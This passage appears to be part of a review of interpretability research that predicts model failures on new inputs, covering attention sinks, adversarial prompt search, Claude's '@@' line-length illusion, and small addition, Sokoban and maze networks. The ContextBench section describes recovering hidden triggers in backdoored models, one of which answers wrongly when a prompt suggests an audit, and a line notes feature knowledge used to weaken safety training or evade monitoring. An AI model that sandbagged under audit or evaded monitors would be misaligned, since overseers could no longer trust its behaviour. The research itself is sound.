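A closer look at the first layer of Llama-2 led to the new prediction. For many tokens, a single head is mainly responsible for distinguishing the first token from later ones, and different heads handle different groups of tokens. If a head treats all the tokens in its group alike, the model should process a series of different tokens from that group as the start of a text, just as it does a single token repeated.

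The researchers built sequences of different tokens from the same group, and these did produce activations far larger than those of ordinary tokens. Someone who knew only that repetition causes trouble would have had little reason to try these sequences, because the groups come from the model's attention heads and the words in a group often have no obvious connection in meaning.

However, Yona and colleagues give only a few examples and do not measure how often the method works. The first-layer behavior was specific to Llama-2, so the groups don't carry over to other models. Even in Llama-2, some words create no false sinks no matter how often they appear, and nobody has explained why. It is also unclear how a false sink leads a model to reproduce training data.

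They also used the mechanism to design a repair, holding the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token except the first. This prevented false sinks in their examples. On five standard tests, Llama-2's scores changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the repair may slightly reduce performance.

### Testing the explanation in other models

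In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar explanation in five models. They first changed the position information attached to the first token, which barely weakened the sink. Next, they forced the 16th token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself, as the first token has to. If this restriction creates sinks, the 16th token should become a second one. The table shows the percentage of heads that gave the 16th token more than 30 percent of their attention on average.

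| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Kiya and colleagues also designed inputs that should have the same effect as this internal edit. They suspected that the effect depends on whether a token's output mixes information from different tokens, rather than on where the token attends. A text made of one repeated token has no different tokens to mix, so every position should develop the very large activations that accompany sinks. If one different token appears in third place, the two tokens before it should keep their large activations and the tokens after it should lose them.

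In Llama-3.2, the large activations appeared at every position in the uniform texts and stopped at the different token in the others, as predicted. The prediction is strong because it specifies where the effect should end. The researchers tested 100 random texts of each kind, and the prediction held consistently in three of the five models. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect was weaker on average and depended on the tokens used.

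Fu and colleagues show that the response to repetition also depends on how a model represents position. When they gave Llama-2 and Bloom a text of one repeated word, the usual attention sink disappeared and attention spread out across the text. This fits the other findings, because if every token looks like the first, none stands out. GPT-2 kept its sink because it adds position information directly to each token's initial activations, so even identical words differ from the start. GPT-OSS also kept its sink, because it has a built-in substitute that can absorb spare attention.

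Some newer designs include a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the main reason for having a sink. A researcher would have to check these details before predicting what repetition will do to a new model.

### Explaining failures after finding them

Researchers can also collect failures first and then look for their cause. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with acronyms in GPT-2 small. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". Using patching, they found that attention heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 matter most. These heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 also belong to the name-prediction circuit.

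To find failures, the researchers used an algorithm that replaces the third word with other nouns. It shifts the word's initial activations in the direction that makes the correct letter less likely, then picks the nearest real noun. They repeated this until they had 1,000 acronyms that GPT-2 got wrong. Words beginning with A were about 6 times more likely to appear among the failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S were about 3 times more likely.

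They then calculated how much each head's output raised or lowered the score of the correct letter. On the failures involving A, all three heads lowered it, and head 10.10 lowered it the most. Its output favored the letter Q. The failures involving S gave the same result.

From the three heads, the researchers knew where to look, but not that A and S would cause errors or that Q would be the wrong answer. The algorithm found the failures using the model's gradients (the direction in which each number should change to increase the error), and it would have worked without any knowledge of the circuit. Because only one word changed, a program could have tried every noun on the list, though García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that trying every combination of words quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs.

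If the explanation is right, GPT-2's wrong answers for other words beginning with A or S should often be Q. Testing new words, including some that the model gets right, would show whether head 10.10 confuses these letters in general or only in the examples that the algorithm selected. Ablating the head should also correct many of the errors. It is still unknown why the head favors Q.

### Searching for text that activates a feature

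An algorithm can search for text that activates a chosen neuron or feature instead of searching for errors. Researchers have done this with images for years by adjusting pixels. Text is harder because words can't change by small amounts, and the search tends to produce gibberish.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, addressed this by rewarding natural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), gives each prompt t the score

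score(t) = f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

Here f is the activation of the chosen neuron, and surprise is high when a language model assigns a token low probability. A larger λ puts more weight on natural text. The algorithm keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ. In every round it uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries 32 variants of each prompt with one token changed, and keeps the best prompt for every λ. It usually runs for 300 rounds.

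One neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e." The search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and responds more strongly to odd combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. People rarely write such combinations, so a search through ordinary text would probably miss them. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. They based this hypothesis on the discovered prompts, and new combinations of phrases could test it.

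The results vary a lot with the starting point. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Only activations above 5 reliably indicate examples, and many unrelated prompts produce lower values.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 715 tasks: 205 features to activate, 500 short stories to edit, and 10 models with hidden triggers. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 and Llama models. A black-box baseline gave GPT-4o a description of each feature and examples of text that activates it, and asked GPT-4o to write text that would activate it more. Another baseline was the text that activated the feature most in a large collection of ordinary text. The comparison counted only reasonably natural text.

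EPO produced a higher activation than GPT-4o for 97.3 percent of the features, and a higher one than the best existing example for 95.1 percent. GPT-4o, which could not see the activations its text produced, beat the best existing example for only 17.3 percent. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one might do better. An improved version of EPO, which periodically uses another model to fill in the less important words, beat the original on 60 percent of features and lost on 37 percent.

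Graham and colleagues used a generous standard for "reasonably natural" text, accepting an average surprise between 3 and 9. Thompson and colleagues had measured an average of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for short extracts of Pythia's training text. The two studies used different models, but text near the upper limit would still be very strange.

Activating a feature is also easier than causing a particular behavior. The story task was to rewrite one sentence so that a different word became the likely continuation, and GPT-4o did best at it. EPO often relied on loopholes. In a story about a healthcare plan, the goal was to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as a description of the plan. EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever," which suggested the skin condition rather than a hasty plan.

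On the models with hidden triggers, EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of attempts and never recovered a longer one. Its target was the model's output, which shows no sign of progress until the whole password is in place. Another model deliberately answered questions wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an audit, and EPO could not recover such a prompt either. The researchers then trained a probe to recognize audit prompts from the model's activations and used the probe's direction as the target. With this target, EPO triggered the behavior almost every time. Using the model's activations made a large difference, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this doesn't show that the method could find an unknown one.

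Researchers have also used knowledge of internal features to design inputs that weaken safety training or evade monitoring.

### Predicting whether new text will activate a feature

*ContextBench* also shows that a feature's description can mislead. The published description of one feature was wrong about what activates it, so the text GPT-4o wrote from that description was aimed at the wrong content. Inputs generated with EPO showed that the feature mostly responds to the number 1. The examples for another feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but names of famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

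Even an accurate description may not say how reliably the feature responds. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this directly. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they gave a language model 15 pieces of text that activate the feature and asked for 10 new ones like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as

sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (all new texts)

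The test used no written descriptions, so that a bad description could not cause a low score. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. A feature that appears to detect harmful requests, for example, might miss many of them, and nobody would notice by looking only at the text that activates it.

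To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature, and 83 percent of those that did, as indistinguishable from the real examples, so people couldn't see the difference that the feature was responding to.

These figures probably make the autoencoder look better than it is, because the researchers excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples and features that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This left 2,061 of the original 10,000. They also found that autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity. Larger autoencoders divide a model's activations into finer concepts, but the labels on those concepts are less reliable for predicting which new prompts will activate them.

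## Inserted characters that make Claude misjudge line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model released in 2024, judges when a line of text is full. The researchers identified the attention heads that count characters and noticed that some of them attend to the symbols "@@" in listings of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, Claude stopped predicting the line break. Most other pairs of characters had a much smaller effect.

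### Predicting a line break

Emails, source code, court rulings and many other documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a document, a model must sometimes choose a newline, the character that ends a line, instead of a word. The model has to work out how full the current line is from a list of tokens, which differ in length and have no character counts attached. It also has to infer the width from the earlier lines.

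In the researchers' main example, a line can hold 50 characters. The current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum." The line has 42 characters, and a space and the word's eight letters would bring it to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin," which brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

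Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### How Claude counts characters

The counting starts in the first layer, where several heads use the previous newline as an attention sink. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the newline. It then shifts its attention to the tokens in the line until none remains on the newline. The share of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains.

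The head converts this into an estimate of the number of characters. Suppose it attends only to the newline for s tokens and can then spread its attention over r tokens. With an average of about 4 characters per token, its two extreme estimates are

all attention on the newline: s × 4

no attention on the newline: (s + r) × 4

When the head divides its attention, it blends the two estimates. It also corrects for token length, raising the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowering it if they are shorter.

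Gurnee and colleagues work through head 1 in layer 0 (both counted from 0), using a slightly higher average of 5 characters per token. This head attends to the newline for about four tokens. During that time, at most three tokens follow the newline, or about 15 characters, and the head's output favors counts between 5 and 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line has about eight tokens, so the default estimate is 8 × 5 = 40 characters. If half its attention is on the newline, a simple average of the two estimates would be (15 + 40) / 2, or about 28.

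The default works well for the line about aluminum. If each word, the number and the comma are one token each, the line has eight tokens and 42 characters. The line "it is up to me to do so" also has eight words, but only 23 characters. Lines like this need the correction, in which short tokens shift the head's output toward counts between 10 and 35.

One head gives only a rough estimate of the character count. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, and Claude adds all the heads' outputs together. Five heads in the first layer explained 93 percent of the variance in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explained 97 percent. The researchers did not analyze the contribution of the layers of neurons, which affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads did.

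### From the count to the newline

Claude represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position along a curve in its activations. At each newline token, it represents the width of the line that just ended in a similar way. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two, attending strongly to the previous newline when the current count is slightly less than the width.

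A single boundary head can't reliably distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. Claude combines several heads, each of which responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In the aluminum example, 8 characters remain, but the word and the space before it take up 9. A feature that detects this mismatch raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum."

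The researchers tested this account by editing Claude's activations. Ablating the part that stores the count had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the count at the end of the aluminum line with the average activations for other counts changed whether Claude predicted a newline.

### Inserting "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. In some cases, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. The program Git uses these symbols in listings of code changes to mark the start of a changed passage. In such a listing, it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the previous newline.

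If the heads respond to "@@" itself rather than to the type of document, they should also attend to it in ordinary prose, where there is no reason to start counting from it. The researchers inserted "@@" at two places in the aluminum example while keeping the line length the same. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and Claude no longer predicted a newline, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

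Given the mechanism, this could happen in two ways. Claude may count the current line from "@@", which would make the count too low. If only 12 characters followed the symbols, for example, the line would seem to have 38 characters left, and "aluminum" would easily fit. Or Claude may count an earlier line from "@@" and store too small a width for it. The current count would then be well above that width, and the boundary heads, which respond to counts just below the width, might not respond.

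Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as a change in the estimated character count, but the changed attention they report starts at newline tokens, where Claude stores the line width. They had already trained probes for both the count and the width, and applying these to the altered prompt would help show which one was wrong.

### Trying 180 pairs of characters

Any strange symbols in the middle of a sentence might disrupt a prediction, so as a control, the researchers inserted 180 two-character sequences at the same two places. Half repeated one character, like "@@", and half used two different characters.

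Most insertions changed the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeating a character made no clear difference. A few sequences had a large effect, including ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and "@@", and most of these seemed related to code or to marks that separate text. The California Attack distracted an attention head in a similar way but had no comparable control.

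If distraction causes the error, the sequences that attract the most attention from the counting heads should also disrupt Claude's judgment of line length the most. The researchers found a correlation between the two. Many of the most disruptive sequences, especially those from code, also changed the heads' attention substantially. This is stronger evidence than the result for "@@" alone, because the explanation also helps account for which other sequences are disruptive.

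A correlation does not prove that the distraction causes the error. Symbols from code might also make Claude less likely to treat the text as prose with a fixed width, which could make a newline less likely even if the count were correct. Researchers could test this by leaving "@@" in the prompt and patching in the heads' original attention. If the newline prediction returned, the distraction would be responsible. The control also used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the same sequences would disrupt other prompts.

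### Comparing two lengths directly

Another experiment makes the alternative explanation less likely. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, which doesn't involve predicting a line break. Inserting "@@" changed Claude's answer here too, whichever order the options came in.

Claude appeared to measure the text from "@@" onward. When the part after "@@" was longer than the other option, Claude chose the other option as the shorter one. We would expect this if "@@" restarts the count, but a general tendency to avoid newlines in code would not explain it. The researchers do not give a success rate for these comparisons.

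The researchers liken the effect to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. They suggest that Claude misapplies a habit learned from code listings. They do not claim that human illusions work the same way.

### What the mechanism contributed

The researchers understood the counting heads before they designed the prompt, but they found "@@" by looking at how the heads behave on more data, not by deriving it from that understanding. Nothing about multiplying a number of tokens by an average length implies that these symbols would attract attention. They did know from the mechanism which heads to examine and what should happen if those heads attended to the wrong place.

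The researchers also predicted only that the insertion would disrupt the count, not by how much, though their account could support a more precise prediction. If "@@" restarts the count of the current line, inserting it right after the newline should make little difference, because Claude would still count nearly all of the line. Moving it toward the end should make the line seem shorter to Claude, and testing next words of different lengths would show how many characters it had failed to count.

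Black-box search could have found the same input. The control experiment was a small search, and it found several other disruptive sequences. A standard keyboard has 32 punctuation marks, which make 1,024 ordered pairs, so a program could easily test all of them in one prompt. But someone would first have to think of testing line breaks with inserted punctuation. The search would also give little reason to expect the same symbols to affect a direct comparison of lengths, while an explanation based on counting gives a reason to expect this.

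### Counting in other models

The paper first appeared in October 2025, and several groups looked for similar mechanisms in open models during 2026. They studied the counting rather than the "@@" illusion, so the evidence for the illusion still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) measures how often models predict a newline where one belongs in 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models succeeded only 12 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Pythia-410M and 71 to 78 percent for Gemma 2 models. The largest GPT-2 model has more parameters than Pythia-410M, so size alone does not explain the difference, and T-Tech suspects the training data. Inserting characters like "@@" would be a poor test of GPT-2, because it rarely predicts the line break even without them.

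Probes could read the position in the line from the activations of all these models, though much less accurately in GPT-2. They worked best between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model, whereas the count in Claude is already clear in the first two layers. But the layer where a count is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most effect. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a clear curve only around layers 18 to 22, although the corresponding part of the activations had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5.

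In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar, roughly helical curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the three directions that contain it made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

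However, when Todd and colleagues patched just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. The training must also have changed something outside the helix that mattered for the task. Someone who knew only about the helix would have expected the patch to reduce the error much more.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a target length remains. They first studied prompts that ask for a sentence with a certain number of words. The heads compare the current position with the target, much as Claude's boundary heads compare the character count with the line width.

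To find other uses for these heads, Dunefsky and colleagues searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output was similar to what they produce near the end of a sentence. The matches included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. As with "@@", they learned this by examining more data after identifying the heads.

They also gave the model prompts containing several random strings of equal length and found that it stores this length at the mark that closes each string. When they patched in activations from the closing marks of shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end early, close to the shorter length. This experiment edited the model's activations, but it suggests a prompt that might have a similar effect. If each earlier string contained an extra closing mark partway through, the model might store too short a length and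 end the next string too soon.

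## Small networks for addition, Sokoban and mazes on unfamiliar inputs

Claude 3.5 Haiku does far more than break lines, and researchers have explained only a small part of how it works. When a small network is trained for a single task, they can try to explain almost everything it computes, which should let them predict its behavior on new inputs more precisely. They have tried this with networks that add numbers, push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and look for cheese in mazes. The predictions are most precise for addition, where researchers can tell which sums the network will get wrong and roughly how often. In Sokoban, they explained why the network fails on large boards, which led to a partial repair. In the mazes, they found where the network represents one of its two goals but not how it chooses between them.

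Size alone does not explain these differences, since some of the addition networks have about 10 million parameters, compared with 3.5 million for the maze network and 1.29 million for the Sokoban network. Addition is probably easier to explain because researchers know a method that always gives the right answer and can look for its steps inside the network.

### Adding from left to right

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the network can't have memorized the answers.

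People add from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column adds up to 10 or more. The network has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, so it must account for carries from columns whose digits it has not yet written.

By examining attention patterns and ablating heads, Quirke and Barez worked out how the network computes the middle digits of an answer. One head adds the two digits in the column itself. Another checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less. The remaining head checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more. The neurons then combine the three results:

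answer digit = last digit of (sᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ₋₁ × cᵢ₋₂)

Here sᵢ is the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the right. For any column, c is 1 if the digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 if they add up to exactly 9 and 0 otherwise. Quirke and Barez did not test the neurons' role directly, but they point out that the heads' results have only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, few enough for the neurons to store an answer for each.

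A column that adds up to 9 produces no carry but passes on any carry it receives. The formula can handle one such column. With two or more in a row, the carry starts too far to the right for the heads to detect it, so the network should get the sum wrong.

### Why 555 + 446 should fail

In 555 + 446 = 1001, the units produce a carry that passes through the tens and hundreds to the thousands. This table compares the correct digits with those from the formula and from a simpler rule that leaves out the term for nines.

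| Column | Digits | Correct answer | Formula | Without the term for nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the thousands digit, the heads check the hundreds digits and the tens digits. Each pair adds up to 9, so the tens produce no carry of their own, and the formula gives 0001.

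*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports a different wrong answer, 0901, which the simpler rule gives. But Quirke and Barez had found that the network does well when a carry passes through only one nine, as in 45 + 55, and the simpler rule would get such sums wrong. Both papers report that the network fails on long carries, but they differ on exactly how it fails.

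The overall error rate helps to decide between the two rules. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The formula fails when a column that produces a carry has two columns adding up to 9 immediately to its left. In a five-digit sum, this can happen in three places, and no two of them can occur together, so the predicted error rate is

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

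The simpler rule would fail on about 17 percent of random sums. Quirke and colleagues tested a one-layer network on a million questions, and it got 12,621 (1.26 percent) wrong. If the questions were random, this is strong evidence for the formula. The match is not exact, perhaps because the network uses a somewhat different method for the first two digits of the answer. Quirke and Barez did not work out that method.

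The evidence from loss is less precise. Loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit, so it is high when p is low. Quirke and Barez report high and unstable loss on sums like 445 + 555 but give no separate figure for them. In their breakdown, the loss for all sums involving a nine is below 0.001, but this category mixes single nines with longer runs, and they warn that the breakdown is not very informative.

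The failure could have been found without knowing the mechanism. A tester might try 99999 + 1 anyway, and at the measured error rate, 100 random sums would include at least one mistake about 72 percent of the time. But the mechanism explains why one nine doesn't cause errors while two can.

The reason training could not fix the problem is less clear. A fourth head could in principle check a fourth column, but when Quirke and Barez trained a network with four heads, two of the heads attended to the same digits. Quirke and colleagues also tried including more long carries in the training data and giving the network extra steps before it had to answer, but neither reduced the final loss. The smallest change that reduced it substantially was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer. One of these two-layer networks, for five-digit addition, made no errors in a million questions.

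### How deeper networks handle carries

Quirke and colleagues found that the accurate networks sort columns into three groups: those that produce a carry, those that don't, and those that are undecided because they add up to 9. To combine two neighboring results, the network keeps the left one unless it is undecided, in which case it takes the right one:

combine(left, right) = right if left is undecided, otherwise left

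In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are both undecided because each pair of digits sums to 9, so the thousands digit depends on the units. The units produce a carry, which makes the thousands digit 1. Repeating this step resolves a chain of carries of any length.

All 27 accurate networks that could add, including those that could also subtract, contained the components this method requires. In a network for five-digit numbers, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components, counting a component separately at each position in the text, and replaced the rest with their average activations. The network retained 94 percent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 instead.

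The same test showed that their account of subtraction was incomplete. In a six-digit network that could both add and subtract, the identified components retained only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37 percent on those with a negative answer. Several heads performed the same function, so ablating them one at a time had made each look unimportant. Restoring about ten of these components raised the figure to at least 94 percent.

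These networks trained on many examples with long carries, so their success on such sums doesn't test them on unfamiliar inputs. It is also unclear how far the method extends to larger models. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that other small transformers also add the digits before dealing with carries, and found suggestive evidence that three language models with 7 billion parameters do the same. But Quirke and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently, by combining memorized results with estimates of the answer's size.

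### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of floors and walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. Planning ahead is important because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there and can make the level impossible.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. They did not explicitly train it to plan. Its three layers each run three times before every move, and it keeps some of its activations from one move to the next.

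Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network stores its plan in a form that people can read. Its activations include 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board. The network stores its plan in 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Other path channels store the player's own movements or combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead.

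When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

They also edited individual channels to make the agent choose a different move, much as the Othello researchers edited discs on an internal board. The table shows how often this worked and compares it with earlier probe-based edits.

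| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Player movements, using a probe | 20.7% |

An edit counted as a success if the researchers could produce any of the alternative moves. In the 2024 study, edits with the box probe succeeded only 49.3 percent of the time when they had to produce one particular direction. The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels contain only the next move. The player-movement channels scored lower partly because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box, and the test did not exclude those moments.

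### How the network builds a plan

The network builds its plan with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the first few moves next to them. Others extend the plan one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two parts meet. The kernels that extend the plan in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so the plan usually turns only when it can't go straight.

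Walls produce negative values. The extension kernels spread these values back along the path, erasing a dead-end route so that another can develop. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers used this account to predict that the network would prefer whichever route it completes first, even if that route is longer. They started the network with two partly completed plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route.

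The agent should take the shortest route on most new levels, because short routes are usually completed first. It does not seem to compare route lengths, although the reward penalizes every step. The test involved setting the network's activations by hand, but a level with a short route full of turns and a slightly longer straight one might produce the same mistake without editing the activations.

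In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested another prediction by changing only the input. They had noticed that the agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. They suspected circling gives the network time to improve its plan. If so, an agent that has already had time to plan should circle less. When they showed the network the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared.

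### Levels that are too large

The network's final layer accepts only 10-by-10 boards. To test larger ones, the researchers replaced this layer with a much smaller probe, which produced the same move as the original 77.9 percent of the time. With the probe, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions.

The researchers also built Sokoban levels to make the network fail. In one design, the agent has to push boxes along a simple but very long zigzag corridor. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones, even with extra time to plan. The researchers had not yet worked out how the network plans, so this was a stress test rather than a prediction based on its planning mechanism.

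The path channels later explained the failure. On a different kind of level, where the search for a route first hits a dead end, the network solved the 20 by 20 version but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. In the largest version, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose each extension multiplies the plan's strength by 0.9. After 10 squares the strength is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which may be enough on a small board. After 40 squares it is about 0.015. Increasing the weights by 20 percent raises the multiplier from 0.9 to 1.08, so the plan no longer fades.

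In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues tried this repair by scaling up the weights that update and maintain the network's stored activations. The network then solved the 40 by 40 level and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The main text of their paper gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives it as 1.2 and shows that the network got stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 board with a factor of 1.4. The correct factor is therefore more likely to be 1.2.

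This experiment combined a new input with an internal edit. It supports the explanation that plans fade with distance, but the original network failed on such boards. The repair also doesn't fully match the explanation. If the kernels of the path channels were the whole problem, scaling only those kernels should have been enough, but it worked less well. Even the successful repair eventually fails on much larger levels.

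Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that searches internally for ways to reach a goal. In 2024, they had tentatively concluded that the network does not compare plans before choosing one, but they changed their view after finding how competing routes suppress each other.

Their account still leaves much of the agent's behavior on new levels unexplained, including when it switches from one box to another and why moving the player one square can change the whole plan. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent tried endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. The path channels show where the network plans to push each box, but nobody has explained how it assigns boxes to targets.

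### Cheese or the corner?

In the maze experiments, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The agent could therefore do well by looking for the cheese or by heading for the top-right corner, just as the network in the toy example could check either the endpoints or the neighbors.

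In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese was outside the corner and the route to it split from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In many of the others, it headed for the corner instead.

They then used three distances to try to predict which goal the agent would pursue: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances to the cheese from the point where the routes separate. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

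The straight-line distance from the point of separation contributed little to the model's accuracy, which fell only to 81.7 percent without it. It is strange that this distance matters at all, since the agent can't walk through walls.

The researchers made these predictions from the mazes and the agent's past behavior, without examining the network. Anyone who knew only where the cheese had been during training could have guessed that the agent might head for the corner instead of the cheese.

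### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network mark the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but they also seem to carry some other information that affects behavior.

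Next, they tried to redirect the agent by raising a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 activations in that layer. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Each p is the probability that the agent takes the correct next step on the shortest route to the target, and t is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates, since an agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would follow a 10-step route without deviating only about 1.3 percent of the time.

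Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, which suggests that the edits did not remove the agent's attraction to the corner.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations change when a maze contains cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. Adding a similar difference for the corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The idea that these edits turn a goal up or down would therefore have correctly predicted only two of the four results.

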